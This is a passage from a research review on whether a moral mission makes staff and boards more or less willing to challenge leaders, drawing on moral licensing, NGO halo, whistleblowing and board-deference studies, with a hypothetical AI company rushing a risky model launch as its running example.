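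Statistical corrections can only estimate what is missing from the published record. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) instead drew studies at random from the literature and reran them online, with samples two and a half times the original size and analyses fixed in advance. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the new data, 8% did, 20% showed the reverse, with good deeds leading to more good deeds, and 72% showed no clear effect. If the true effects are as small as those in the new data, the typical original study had only about an 11% chance of detecting its effect.

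The founding experiment has replicated little better. Donnelly and colleagues note that one large project, Many Labs 3, reproduced Monin and Miller's effect at a smaller size. But *Licensing via Credentials* repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments online, and FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Reviewers had approved the plan before anyone collected data. One of them, Ethan Meyers, raised a more basic objection in the reviews published with Chambers (2023), *Revisiting moral licensing*. Meyers argued that the credentials theory is about how people interpret a later act, which the original experiment never measured.

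Part of the theory may still hold when people are observed. Rotella and colleagues compared observed and unobserved people across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found no licensing among unobserved people and a fairly large effect, about half a standard deviation, among people who knew that others could see what they did. They suggest that people license themselves when they have a reputation to draw on. This could explain the failures in online experiments, where participants are usually alone. However, the large estimate comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.79 standard deviations.

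If Rotella and colleagues are right, List and Momeni's explanation of their result is doubtful, because the workers in their experiment were anonymous and online. Executives and directors, by contrast, act in front of people who know their record. Rotella and colleagues also found no sign that licensing was stronger when the later act was morally ambiguous. That counts against the suggestion that a good safety record does most harm when a test result is hard to interpret, although the researchers used their own judgment to rate how ambiguous each act was.

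Observers can also license other people's lapses. *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) found that they excused a blatant offence if the offender's earlier good deeds were in a different area, but saw the offender as a hypocrite if the deeds were in the same area. This suggests that observers would be unlikely to excuse an obvious safety violation by a chief executive known for safety, but more willing to excuse the same executive for misleading investors. Licensing is still possible in such a company, but it is too uncertain to be the main explanation of why people there keep quiet.

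### Moral conviction, authority and fair procedure

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that one's view on an issue reflects a basic truth about right and wrong. She and her colleagues measure it by asking people how closely their position on an issue is connected to their core moral beliefs. Someone may have a moral conviction about abortion but not about taxes.

In *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Bauman and Lytle used a Supreme Court case as a natural experiment. The Court ruled in 2006 that an Oregon law allowing doctors to help terminally ill patients die could stand. In a national sample of Americans, those with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the Court less to decide the matter, and opponents with such convictions were less willing to accept the ruling. Believing beforehand that the Court was legitimate did not make them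 defer. People with strong religious convictions tended to trust the Court more, so caring strongly about the issue can't by itself explain the pattern.

Moral conviction also helps people hold out against a majority. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put people who opposed torture into a group whose other members appeared to support it. Those with stronger moral convictions yielded less. This suggests that a researcher whose colleagues all support a launch plan is more likely to speak up about a flaw if she sees it as a moral matter rather than a technical one.

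The same conviction can make people care less about how a decision is made. In April 2000, armed federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives' home in Miami so that he could rejoin his father. Skitka and Mullen (2002) surveyed Americans before and after the raid. People with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged whether the authorities had acted fairly mainly by whether they got the outcome they wanted. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Skitka and Houston (2001), participants who believed a murder suspect was guilty thought his death about equally fair whether it followed a full trial or a vigilante killed him.

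Napier and Tyler (2008) reanalysed data from this research and found that fair procedure still mattered to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen replied that moral conviction often overrides concern for fair procedure. It is safer to conclude that people who get the outcome they think is right give less weight to unfair procedure but do not ignore it.

Attachment to an outcome leads people both to resist leaders and to tolerate their misconduct. Most people accept some decisions they dislike because the right person made them in the right way. People with a moral conviction judge the result by their own standard, so rank and procedure matter less to them. They won't obey a leader who goes against the conviction just because he or she has authority, and a missed consultation or a broken rule will seem minor to them if the leader serves it.

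A researcher whose model has failed its pathogen test may fight the launch, even after the board has approved it, if she believes nobody should release such a model. If she believes instead that the most careful company must stay ahead, she may accept both the launch and the vague briefing that got it past the directors. She could be equally idealistic in both cases. A director with strong convictions about safety might likewise forgive a chief executive who delayed a release without consulting the board, although the executive's next unilateral decision could be to speed one up. This should worry boards in particular, because most of their power consists of procedures.

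The studies of the Court and the raid did not randomly assign people's convictions, so something else about those people could partly explain the results. Participants were also judging public controversies in which they had no job to lose, and they faced no penalty for telling a survey that the Supreme Court was wrong.

### Obeying for a cause, and holding back in front of a leader

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, a researcher told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, supposedly to study learning. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by Mere Authority*, argue that the volunteers were cooperating with a cause they believed in, the advance of science. The more common interpretation is that ordinary people follow orders.

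Milgram's experimenter used a set of prompts on people who hesitated. One was "The experiment requires that you continue", and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." In an online version of the experiment without shocks, participants had to choose insulting words for groups of people who became steadily more likeable, and different participants received different prompts. Participants continued further the more their prompt appealed to the goals of science, and stopped sooner the more it sounded like an order.

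Insulting strangers on a web page is a mild harm, but of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing the effect of how a leader invokes a mission. A chief executive who says the mission needs a launch may win more cooperation than one who simply insists on it, because employees can then see going along as their own contribution. The effect depends on employees accepting that the request serves the mission, which a dissenter would dispute.

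Charisma may silence people in a different way. In *The Awestruck Effect*, Menges, Kilduff and colleagues (2015) found that followers held back their emotions in front of charismatic leaders but not in front of leaders who paid attention to each person individually. They suggest the reason is awe, which makes people feel small and careful about how they behave. This goes against the common view that charismatic leaders get followers to open up.

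A researcher who hides her emotions in front of an admired founder could still object in a blunt memo afterwards. But colleagues often discover one another's doubts through a frown or an uneasy laugh, and if everyone suppresses these, each may conclude that the others agree. Awe could then contribute to pluralistic ignorance even if it never stopped anyone from speaking. In *The Atlantic* in 2014, Adam Grant described further work led by Menges in which audiences scrutinized an emotional speech less and remembered less of it, but believed they remembered more. A director might likewise scrutinize a stirring presentation less and leave feeling better informed than she is.

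### From online jobs to a boardroom

The workplace experiments give strong evidence of cause and effect because List and Momeni, and Burbano and Chiles, controlled which message each worker read. They also observed what workers did instead of relying on them to admit misconduct. But the workers were strangers doing a short task for a few dollars, and they risked little more than a bad rating. An employee at an AI company may have spent years there and may risk losing friends, a visa and a fortune in shares.

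Most of the workers in these experiments learned of the employer's good works only after taking the job, so the experiments also don't show how people come to work for a cause. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) varied what more than 1,100 job seekers heard beforehand. According to Chicago Booth Review, mentioning a benefit to underprivileged children increased interest in the job by 26%, nearly as much as raising pay from $11 to $15 an hour, and the people it attracted worked faster and for longer. A company with a safety mission probably also attracts unusual people, and the mission may then affect them differently from workers who never chose it.

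The type of misconduct matters even more than the setting. A worker who lies about a phone call gains at the employer's expense, whereas the researcher in the pathogen example might hide a test result to benefit the company. Gratitude that keeps someone from cheating a virtuous employer could also make it harder for them to embarrass that employer. Burbano and Chiles's results are therefore a poor guide to whether a mission makes people speak up, even if they are right about honesty.

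None of the experiments involved a safety mission or a board. In a closer test, experienced directors would all review the same risky launch, with board papers that mention in one line that testing is incomplete. Half would read that the company exists to protect humanity from dangerous AI, and half would read that it sells useful software. The experimenter would count how many in each group asked to see the test results before voting.

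## Surveys and interviews in charities and other mission-driven organizations

Other researchers have surveyed and interviewed people who have given years to a cause in charities, zoos, hospitals and government agencies. Researchers can't randomly assign devotion to a cause, so these studies are worse than experiments at separating cause from coincidence. Their results seem to conflict. Interviews in charities link devotion to misconduct and to colleagues who overlook it, but in surveys about fraud, the most devoted staff are the most likely to say they would report it.

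### Misconduct in charities

De Bruin Cardoso, who developed the idea of the NGO halo, used to advise the United Nations and various NGOs on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. She recalls that these organizations typically had procedures an auditor could check, but the procedures did not always work. She wondered whether people in NGOs saw little need for them because they took one another's goodness for granted.

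For *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs*, de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues interviewed 34 charity staff and volunteers around the world, who described 151 cases of unethical behaviour, ranging from discrimination and exploitation to financial mismanagement. Corrupt hiring, such as favouritism and nepotism, came up most often, in 47% of the interviews. The researchers tied 139 of the cases (92%) to one of the framework's three routes from halo to misconduct.

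Moral naivety, in which people trust colleagues instead of overseeing them, accounted for 45% of the cases. Interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels", and organizations gave offenders another chance or failed to enforce their own codes of conduct. Moral superiority accounted for 25%, and weak accountability encouraged it. Moral justification, the belief that the mission excuses the means, accounted for 22%. In these cases, staff typically falsified or misrepresented figures sent to donors, or failed to follow up on misconduct because the mission came first.

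These percentages describe how the researchers sorted the cases and don't establish what caused them. De Bruin Cardoso worked out the three routes before the interviews, then related the cases to them. The routes are also broad. A charity that doesn't enforce its code of conduct may trust its staff too much, but it may also be short of money or afraid of a lawsuit, and nepotism also occurs in companies with no noble purpose. To learn whether the halo makes nepotism more likely, researchers would have to compare charities that glorify themselves with similar ones that don't, and these 34 interviews can't provide that comparison. The 151 cases also aren't independent, since each interviewee supplied more than four on average. De Bruin Cardoso and her co-authors accept that they can't show the halo to be the sole or main cause.

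A later questionnaire study, *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein), developed the first scale for measuring the halo and found that a stronger halo went with more unethical behaviour. *The Dark Side of the NGO Halo*, de Bruin Cardoso's summary of her doctoral research, draws on two studies with 804 people in total and describes the effect as moderate. If that means a correlation of about 0.3, as is conventional, differences in the halo would account for about a tenth of the differences in behaviour. *'NGO halo effect' associated with unethical behaviour in & by charities* (May, 2024) describes a 2023 survey from this research, in which 256 charity employees strongly believed that their cause was "sacred". De Bruin Cardoso told May that staff and volunteers also strongly believed it was acceptable to achieve the mission by any means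 necessary.

The causation could run the other way. De Bruin Cardoso's framework draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. Someone who has inflated a charity's results for donors has a motive to decide afterwards that the cause is sacred, because that belief would ease the discomfort.

Neither study measured dissent. If an organization gave an offender another chance, somebody there probably decided not to pursue the matter, but the studies don't show that the most devoted people were the least likely to speak up.

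### Devoted staff and fraud

*Whistleblowing at Social Mission Organizations* addresses dissent more directly. In this vignette study, employees of organizations with a social mission read about an invented case of either stolen assets or fraudulent financial reporting and said what they would do. Those whose own values matched their organization's were more willing to report both kinds of fraud. They also tended to have more rational loyalty, meaning loyalty to the stated mission, and this loyalty statistically accounted for their greater willingness to report.

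This is the most direct support so far for the view that a mission gives insiders a standard to enforce, but it is limited. The conference abstract reports the direction of the effect but not its size or the number of participants. The analysis links values to loyalty and loyalty to reporting, but it can't establish which came first.

*Are not-for-profit employees more willing (or likely) to be whistleblowers?* (2019) reports a study in which 107 people with a background in bookkeeping or accounting responded to a fraud scenario. Nonprofit employees were more likely than other employees to say they would report the fraud, though this may partly reflect who chooses to work for a nonprofit. Within nonprofits, people with a stronger emotional attachment to their employer were more willing to report, while in for-profit companies attachment made no clear difference. It is unclear which pattern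 would hold at a public benefit corporation whose staff believe in the mission and also own valuable shares.

For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers about the meaning of their work, then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada to test their findings. Many keepers felt a calling, a sense of moral duty to do this work. Those who felt it more strongly found more meaning in the job and gave up more pay, personal time and comfort for it. They also held their zoo to a higher standard. According to BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, people with a calling were more satisfied with their work, even though it could be dangerous and poorly paid.

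Employees may hold their employer to a higher standard without confronting it. A calling may even weaken the confrontation, because a zookeeper who believes that quitting would betray the animals can't credibly threaten to leave, as Hirschman's loyal critics must be able to do. Managers can ask a great deal of such people, including that they put up with decisions they think are wrong.

### What people say they would do, and what they do

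The fraud scenarios measured intentions, which are a poor guide to actual whistleblowing. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites an experiment in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had the chance, and notes that people overstate their willingness to do so. Intentions and actual reporting can also have different causes. In studies of hypothetical cases, people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but a field experiment on actual reporting found the opposite.

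Dungan and colleagues could compare intentions with behaviour because a 2010 US government survey had asked about both. Of the 42,020 federal employees who took part, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had told someone with the power to act, such as a supervisor or an inspector general, while 1,312 had told nobody. Most of the others had told only friends, family or co-workers. The researchers then looked for characteristics that went with reporting:

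| Characteristic of the employee | Stated willingness to report | Whether the employee had reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern for other people and society | Higher | More often |
| Concern about harming colleagues or the agency's reputation | Lower | Less often |
| Fear of reprisal | Lower | No clear difference |
| Interest in bonuses, promotion and similar benefits | Higher | No clear difference |
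| Understanding of which bodies handle reports | Higher | More often |

The first characteristic closely resembles what researchers call public service motivation, a wish to serve the public through one's work. It had the strongest association with both the intention to report and actual reporting. A one-point rise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32. Among employees who had either reported the wrongdoing or told nobody, 57% had reported it, and a one-point rise would bring that to about 64%. A one-point rise in concern about harming colleagues or the agency would lower the 57% to about 54%, though this association became borderline after the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

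These figures are also self-reported and were all collected at one time. An employee who had reported a colleague might afterwards describe herself as caring about others. One statement used to measure this concern was about willingness to "go to bat for the rights of others" even in the face of ridicule, which nearly describes whistleblowing.

The result on fear needs similar caution. Employees who had suffered for reporting would probably be more afraid by the time of the survey, which would hide any tendency for fearful people to stay quiet. Employees who cared more about anonymity and protection from reprisal were in fact less likely to have reported.

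Dungan and colleagues' negative result for loyalty does not necessarily contradict the study of social mission organizations, because the two studies measured different kinds of loyalty. The federal survey covered concerns about getting people into trouble, straining relationships with co-workers and damaging the agency's reputation, not loyalty to a mission. A person can feel both kinds strongly, and they are hard to separate at an AI company founded on the argument that its lead protects humanity. An employee who believes that argument may keep quiet rather than embarrass the company, even if they care greatly about others.

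*Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) reports that thinking more abstractly leads people who value loyalty to blow the whistle. Talk about a mission might therefore encourage employees to report wrongdoing if it shifts their attention from a particular colleague to their shared purpose.

Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, used the same federal survey and a separate vignette experiment to study close-knit groups. Members were less likely to report someone inside the group and more likely to report someone outside it. Bergemann and Aven suggest that people protect their friends but also count on those friends for support against outsiders. They cite a study of the US Naval Academy in which 30% of midshipmen had failed to report honour code violations out of loyalty to their peers.

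At an AI company, a close-knit safety team might openly criticize the product team but say nothing about a careless test by one of its own members. If the mission makes employees see the whole company as one group, the chief executive becomes an insider too, and employees are most likely to criticize rival companies and regulators.

### Theft from the mission and harm done for it

The charity interviews and the fraud surveys partly cover different kinds of wrongdoing. Someone who steals from a charity takes money from the cause, so a devoted colleague has good reason to report the theft. Someone who exaggerates the charity's results to win a grant may be trying to help the cause, which Umphress and Bingham call unethical pro-organizational behaviour, and a devoted colleague will be torn about reporting it. Nepotism and harassment rarely help the cause, but they can persist because people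 trust the offender, which may be why naivety accounts for so many of the interview cases.

Some conflict remains, because both literatures cover misleading reporting. Charities can use fraudulent accounts to look better to donors, and de Bruin Cardoso and her co-authors trace this kind of misreporting to moral justification. Devoted staff in the vignette study were more willing to report such fraud, but in the interviews devotion seems to have led some staff to commit it.

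The most likely explanation is that a vignette makes wrongdoing easy to recognize. A reader who is told that a finance manager falsified the accounts knows it is fraud. In a real charity, the person who picks a flattering figure may call it a simplification, and colleagues have to work out whether it is fraud. Dungan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Federal employees who had more doubts about whether wrongdoing was serious enough, or whether they could prove it, were less likely to have reported what they saw. A person might truthfully say she would report fraud, then fail to recognize it when a colleague she admires commits it for a good cause.

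A hurried AI release resembles the flattering figure more than the theft. In the example of the failed pathogen test, nobody is stealing, the danger is uncertain, and the chief executive can present the launch as serving the mission. The survey evidence is weakest on this kind of wrongdoing. Of the wrongdoing that the federal employees described, 60% was waste and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety. The studies of mission-driven staff mostly concern money or mistreatment of people, so the finding that staff who believe in the mission are willing to report fraud may not extend to those who think a launch is premature.

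### Fear, futility and the boss

Even where a mission matters, employees have other reasons to speak up or keep quiet. In *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2022) reviewed 158 papers on how employees raise concerns and suggestions with their superiors. A key result in the review comes from Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), who combined earlier studies with their own six-month survey. They concluded that speaking up depends most on whether people think it will have any effect, while holding back depends most on psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without suffering for it. An employee may therefore make many suggestions and still conceal her most serious worry.

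A safety mission could encourage employees to speak up, because they might expect leaders who talk constantly about safety to act on a warning and not to punish the person who raised it. But employees also learn from what happened to the last person who objected, and a statement of purpose probably can't compensate for a manager who has repeatedly ignored warnings. The research doesn't establish how much of employees' willingness to speak up is due to the mission. Morrison identifies ethical objections as the field's biggest gap, because researchers have tended to equate helpful speech with speech that helps the organization, and the standard questionnaires don't ask about misconduct, harassment or fraud.

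Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Morrison describes a study of 33 countries that measured how far people accept inequalities of power. Where acceptance was greater, employees were more likely to keep quiet out of resignation or to protect others, but no more likely to do so out of fear. A shared mission could plausibly increase this protective silence even where employees feel safe. New reporting channels may not prevent it. Employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might upset the group.

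Handwerker, in *How Your Coworkers' Morals Can Help You Do the Right Thing*, describes a survey of 134 hospital employees and their supervisors by Debra Shapiro and two colleagues. Employees with a stronger moral identity pointed out harmful practices more often, especially if they got on well with their supervisor, but even they hesitated when the relationship was poor. Morrison reports that employees speak up more as their relationship with a leader improves, then less when the two become very close. This is a risk for any company whose senior staff are old friends of the founders.

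Shapiro and her colleagues also found that employees with a weak moral identity spoke up more when their co-workers openly displayed moral commitments. This seems to conflict with the NGO halo, since charities full of "heroes" and "angels" display plenty of moral commitment. Perhaps an open display can remind people of a standard, while people who call their colleagues angels assume those colleagues already meet it.

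### Surveys of staff at AI companies

No survey yet gives an adequate picture of whether staff at safety-focused AI companies feel able to raise concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares or the right to them.

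The headline overstates what the workers said about safety. The 82% would include both a worker who once let an inflated accuracy figure pass and one who concealed a dangerous flaw. Most people in any industry have probably held back a comment in at least one meeting, and there is no comparable figure for workers elsewhere. The question also covered only silence when speaking up felt professionally risky, so it would miss anyone who kept quiet because they trusted the leaders or were devoted to the mission. Those people matter most for judging the mission's effect.

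Mousicos also reports that 72% of those surveyed would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Supporting a pause in a survey while staying silent in meetings could be a sign of pluralistic ignorance. Testing this would require asking workers both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, surveyed companies about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were private. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* later reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. A published policy lets employees see what a company has promised them, but they may still doubt that it will keep the promise.

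The nonprofit AIWI campaigns for better protection of AI employees who raise concerns. It states in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing campaign are likely to be sympathetic to it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

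Companies can also make staff harder to reach. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Frightened employees may be the least willing to answer a stranger's questionnaire, so a survey of volunteers could underestimate fear. It could instead overestimate fear if angry employees are the most willing to respond.

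AIWI has tried to reduce these problems in a survey it developed with Coventry University, open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they know about. Participation is anonymous, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To exclude impostors, AIWI recruits through channels it can check and includes small questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare or rank the companies. The report would therefore omit the most useful comparison, between staff at Anthropic or OpenAI and people doing similar work at Meta or Microsoft.

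## Studies of when corporate boards defer to chief executives

Outside directors hold no executive post at the company and often have a career elsewhere, so they have less to lose by dissenting than employees, who may keep quiet for fear of losing a job or their shares. It is also the directors' job to check the chief executive, but in a survey of more than 800 American directors, 43% said they had difficulty voicing dissent (Corporate Compliance Insights, *PwC's 2019 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 2019). Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) list problems that boards have missed or let pass, including fraud, overpriced acquisitions and the backdating of stock options in the late 1990s, which went undiscovered for several years.

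Nearly all of this research concerns companies that exist to make money, so it explains why directors in general stay quiet better than it explains how a moral mission affects their deference.

### Doubts that directors don't know they share

In *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies (more than 200 companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review). They were looking for pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think they are alone in their doubts. When a company was doing badly, its directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise those concerns in meetings, and their boards were less likely to change course.

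Suppose a company has been losing ground for two years, and six of its nine directors privately doubt the chief executive's strategy. Each of the six believes that only one other director shares her doubts. She would object if she thought she could win a majority, but she expects to lose seven to two and look like a troublemaker. So each of them asks a mild question about timing and lets the item pass. The minutes record unanimous support, although the strategy would have lost a secret ballot six to three.

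Each doubter has now watched eight colleagues accept the plan, so by the next meeting she may believe she is the only one with doubts. A single objection might not correct her, because each of the other five doubters can assume the speaker is the one ally she had already counted on. She would need to hear a second objection to realize that she had underestimated the number of doubters. To an outsider, this board looks the same as one whose members have no doubts.

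Westphal and Bednar also found that the mistake depended on directors' similarity and friendships. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it was most likely on boards whose members differed in gender, education and working background and had few friendships with one another. This contradicts the common idea that boards of friends are the ones that stay silent. Benoît Monin, one of the psychologists behind moral licensing, told the magazine that social ties can either encourage or discourage people from expressing doubt, and that researchers don't yet know when each happens. Directors who are old friends may be good at noticing one another's doubts, but they may also have fewer of them.

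The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-report. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* notes that most studies of the subject compare people's own views with their guesses about the group's views at a single moment, so part of the gap between them may come from poor guessing or a wish to look good. Directors of struggling companies, for example, have an obvious motive to tell researchers that they had doubts all along.

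Experiments make the mechanism more credible. In 1968 Latané and Darley piped what looked like smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75% of those who were alone, compared with 38% in groups of three. Group members later said they had watched the others for signs of alarm and tried to look calm themselves. Going along with a group can also change what people think. Simply Psychology describes a study at Princeton in which students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking. Over the following months, the men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm. Directors who hide their doubts may similarly lose them over time.

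Silence also misleads the chief executive. *Set up for a Fall* used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007 to study the effects of flattery and agreement. Chief executives who received a great deal of both became overconfident and were slower to change a failing strategy. Their companies' poor results tended to persist, which may have made the executives more likely to lose their jobs.

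### What happens to directors who object

Directors may also keep quiet because they correctly expect other directors to shun them for challenging management. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and combined their answers with records of four kinds of reform that gave boards more control over management. Directors who had taken part in such reforms on one board were more likely to experience "social distancing", a form of shunning, from fellow directors on their other boards. The distancing was worst for directors of low or middling status.

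The shunning seems to have worked, since directors who had recently experienced it, directly or indirectly, were less likely to take part in further reforms. A chief executive could therefore benefit without punishing anyone, because others in the director's professional circle did the shunning.

Chu and Davis (2016) found that the dense network of shared directors connecting large American companies later broke up, as companies in the 2000s stopped preferring candidates who already sat on many boards. In 2000, 61 people sat on five or more major boards, but by 2012 only one did. Directors who sit on only one board can't be shunned on others. The sanction could survive in smaller circles where directors, investors and founders still meet constantly, and Silicon Valley may be one of them, but Westphal and Khanna's survey can't establish that.

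Benton (2017), in *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?*, argues that when the old network let corporate leaders protect one another from shareholders, they were freer to consider workers and communities. The solidarity that discouraged directors from dissenting could also have protected an executive who gave up profit for a good cause. A safety-focused company faces the same trade-off, since whatever protects its leaders from investors who want a faster launch may also protect them from directors who want a slower one.

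### Independent chairs and appointed critics

The economist Randall Morck has argued that directors submit to chief executives for much the same reason that Stanley Milgram's volunteers obeyed the experimenter. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, most volunteers kept giving shocks up to the maximum. When two people posing as volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the maximum. When two experimenters disagreed in front of the volunteer about whether to continue, nobody did.

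Morck concluded that boards need rival authorities and visible dissent. A chair independent of the chief executive could serve as a rival authority, and a devil's advocate, formally assigned to argue against a proposal, could provide the dissent. If Haslam, Reicher and Birney are right that Milgram's volunteers were cooperating with a cause they believed in, rival authority may be less useful on a mission-driven board, because the independent chair would have to persuade the other directors that a proposal did not serve the cause.

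Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues report in *Too Unsafe to Monitor?* that many studies and reviews have found no support, or only mixed support, for the belief that having independent directors or an independent chair improves a board's monitoring. Boards with and without them are hard to compare because companies choose their own board structures, often in response to trouble. A company that has just appointed an independent chair may have needed more monitoring than most.

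Independence might not solve the problem either. It removes one motive for protecting the chief executive, but the economist Nadya Malenko points out that even completely independent directors may be reluctant to disagree with the prevailing view. Directors also know less about the company than its managers do. The Hoover Institution's *Director Kitchen Cabinets* notes that they must judge strategy and risk while spending only a limited number of days with the company each year.

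Veltrop and his colleagues filmed seven board meetings at five Australian financial institutions and found 16 substantial disagreements between directors and the chief executive. Every board had a separate chair and nearly all the members were outside directors, which is the standard remedy for deference to a chief executive, but the disagreements still went very differently. Some chairs calmed the discussion and asked each director for a view. Others joined the argument or said nothing, and directors on their boards often quarrelled without settling the matter.

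The researchers then surveyed 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. The more directors disagreed with the chief executive, the less they tended to monitor that executive, apparently because they expected colleagues to react badly. The tendency was weaker where the chair encouraged people to contribute. This is the best evidence here for a practical remedy, but the five Australian boards had asked for a performance review, so they may have been unusually open to criticism. In the Dutch survey, directors might have given the chair credit for a board that already worked well.

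Evidence for appointed critics is weaker still. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that boards should appoint devil's advocates, warn directors about pluralistic ignorance, and have them write down a plan's pros and cons anonymously for someone to read aloud. These are sensible inferences from the survey, but it could not test them. On the nine-person board, anonymous notes would show that six directors had doubts. A devil's advocate might not bring any of those doubts out, because everyone knows the critic is playing a part, though hearing a serious objection could make it easier for a real doubter to join in.

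Research outside the boardroom offers some support for the anonymous method. Simply Psychology describes research in which men became more willing to act on their support for gender equity after learning how widely other men shared it. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) models mathematically how misperceptions of other people's views spread through societies, and its results favour sharing accurate information in cultures with flexible norms. The anonymous method may therefore be less promising on a board that prizes unity.

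### Whether good works protect a chief executive

If a chief executive's moral goodness makes directors more deferential, they should be slower to dismiss one with a record of good works. Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin (2017) tested something close to this in *Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, which covered 441 Fortune 500 companies and 98 dismissals from 2003 to 2008. They identified the dismissals from press reports because boards rarely admit to firing anyone. They inferred social spending from a rating agency's scores for how companies treated employees and communities and how they performed on diversity, the environment and product quality, assuming that companies with higher scores had invested more.

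Hubbard told Hardy (2018), in *When 'Doing Good' Has Its Downsides*, that on average a company's social record had no link to whether its chief executive was dismissed. The researchers found a link only when they also considered the company's share performance. The table gives their estimates of the chance of dismissal in a year. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average social rating.

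| Previous year's share return, relative to the industry | Low social rating | High social rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good (about 25 percentage points ahead) | 3.05% | about 1.4% |
| Poor (about 31 points behind) | 4.15% | 7.64% |
| Very poor (about 59 points behind) | 4.82% | 14.7% |

Executives with a high social rating were 53% less likely to be out of a job than those with a low one when returns were good, but 84% more likely when returns were poor. An average over all the executives concealed both effects because they ran in opposite directions.

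The table also shows how the risk of dismissal varied with the share price. Between a good year and a very poor one, the risk rose from about 3% to about 5% for executives with a low social rating, and roughly tenfold for those with a high rating. Boards with socially responsible chief executives therefore responded more to financial results than other boards did, which is the opposite of general deference.

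Hubbard and his colleagues think directors judge a chief executive's social spending by the company's profits. After a good year, the chief executive seems to have served both shareholders and everyone else, but after a bad one, the same spending looks like a distraction from the company's main purpose. Hubbard told Hardy that boards in trouble look for something to blame, and that social spending is an easy choice because it is conspicuous.

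The percentages are uncertain because they come from a statistical model fitted to fewer than 100 dismissals, and because companies with high ratings probably differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Dismissal is also a late and drastic step, so the data would not include a director who forced a chief executive to drop a bad plan but kept the executive in the job.

*From a shareholder to stakeholder orientation* (Shin, Lee and Bansal, 2022) conflicts with part of this result. Shin, Lee and Bansal examined dismissals of chief executives at large American companies from 1980 to 2015. Before the 2000s, social responsibility made chief executives more likely to lose their jobs after poor results, as Hubbard and his colleagues found, but after the early 2000s it made them less likely to. They argue that when directors can't tell why a company is failing, they consider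 whether its chief executive has been doing what respectable companies do. In the 1990s shareholder value was fashionable, so boards were more patient with executives who laid off staff and sold unrelated businesses. Social responsibility became more respectable after the accounting fraud at Enron and the financial crisis.

The change in fashion doesn't easily explain why the two studies conflict, because social responsibility should already have been helping chief executives from 2003 to 2008. Most of the protection that Shin and his co-authors found may have come after 2008, or the two teams' different methods may explain the conflict. Either way, a good social record doesn't always affect boards the same way. If Shin and his co-authors are right, an AI company's safety mission would protect its chief executive for as long as directors and the people they respect regard safety as part of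 running such a company well.

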